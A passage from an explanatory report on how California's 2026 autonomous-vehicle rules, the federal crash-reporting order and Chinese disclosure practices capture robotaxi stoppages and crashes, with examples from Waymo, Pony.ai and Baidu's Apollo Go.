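California's new reports would include much of the information missing for Wuhan. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a company must state how many minutes a stuck car stood in the road, the speed limit there, how staff tried to move it, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. Before these rules, the DMV had learned of such stoppages only from social media and the news.

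Companies must also report failures of the driving system, and test fleets must report hard braking on faster roads. The DMV is phasing in parts of the package, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), so there may not be enough data to compare companies for some time.

The definition of a stoppage covers only a driverless car that cannot continue and that someone must collect or drive away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 40 minutes and then carries on by itself might not count. The California State Assembly gives Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco in December 2025 as an example of the problem, but adds that those cars eventually completed their trips. On a literal reading, many of them would not have needed a report. The reported time also runs until someone drives the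 car away, which may not be when help reaches the passengers.

The federal order is weaker on outages because it covers crashes. If the Wuhan outage had happened in Texas, the federal database would probably have recorded the collisions with stopped robotaxis, but not the robotaxis that stopped without being hit. Companies reported 927 crashes under the order in the 12 months before June 2026, but nobody can tell whether that is a lot without knowing how far the cars drove.

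Public reports can also show what caused a crash. In October 2021, for example, one of Pony.ai's test cars in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the federal regulator's published findings, the cause was a tiny rounding error, which the software could mistake for a sign that the car was in the wrong place and respond to by shutting down the driving system. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. Pony.ai corrected the code, and the recall covered only three vehicles, but any other developer could read the findings and check its own software.

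In China, some incidents become public only because someone other than the operator describes them. Hello's collision of 28 November 2025, for example, became public through the passenger's account.

Most American companies publish too little mileage for outsiders to calculate a rate from their crash reports, and Chinese companies publish mileage but not crashes. By October 2025, Baidu's Apollo Go had driven more than 140 million kilometres without a safety operator, according to City News Service. If nobody had been seriously injured over that distance, the rule of three would put the serious-injury rate below about one per 47 million kilometres. To make that calculation, outsiders would only need Baidu to publish the number of serious injuries.
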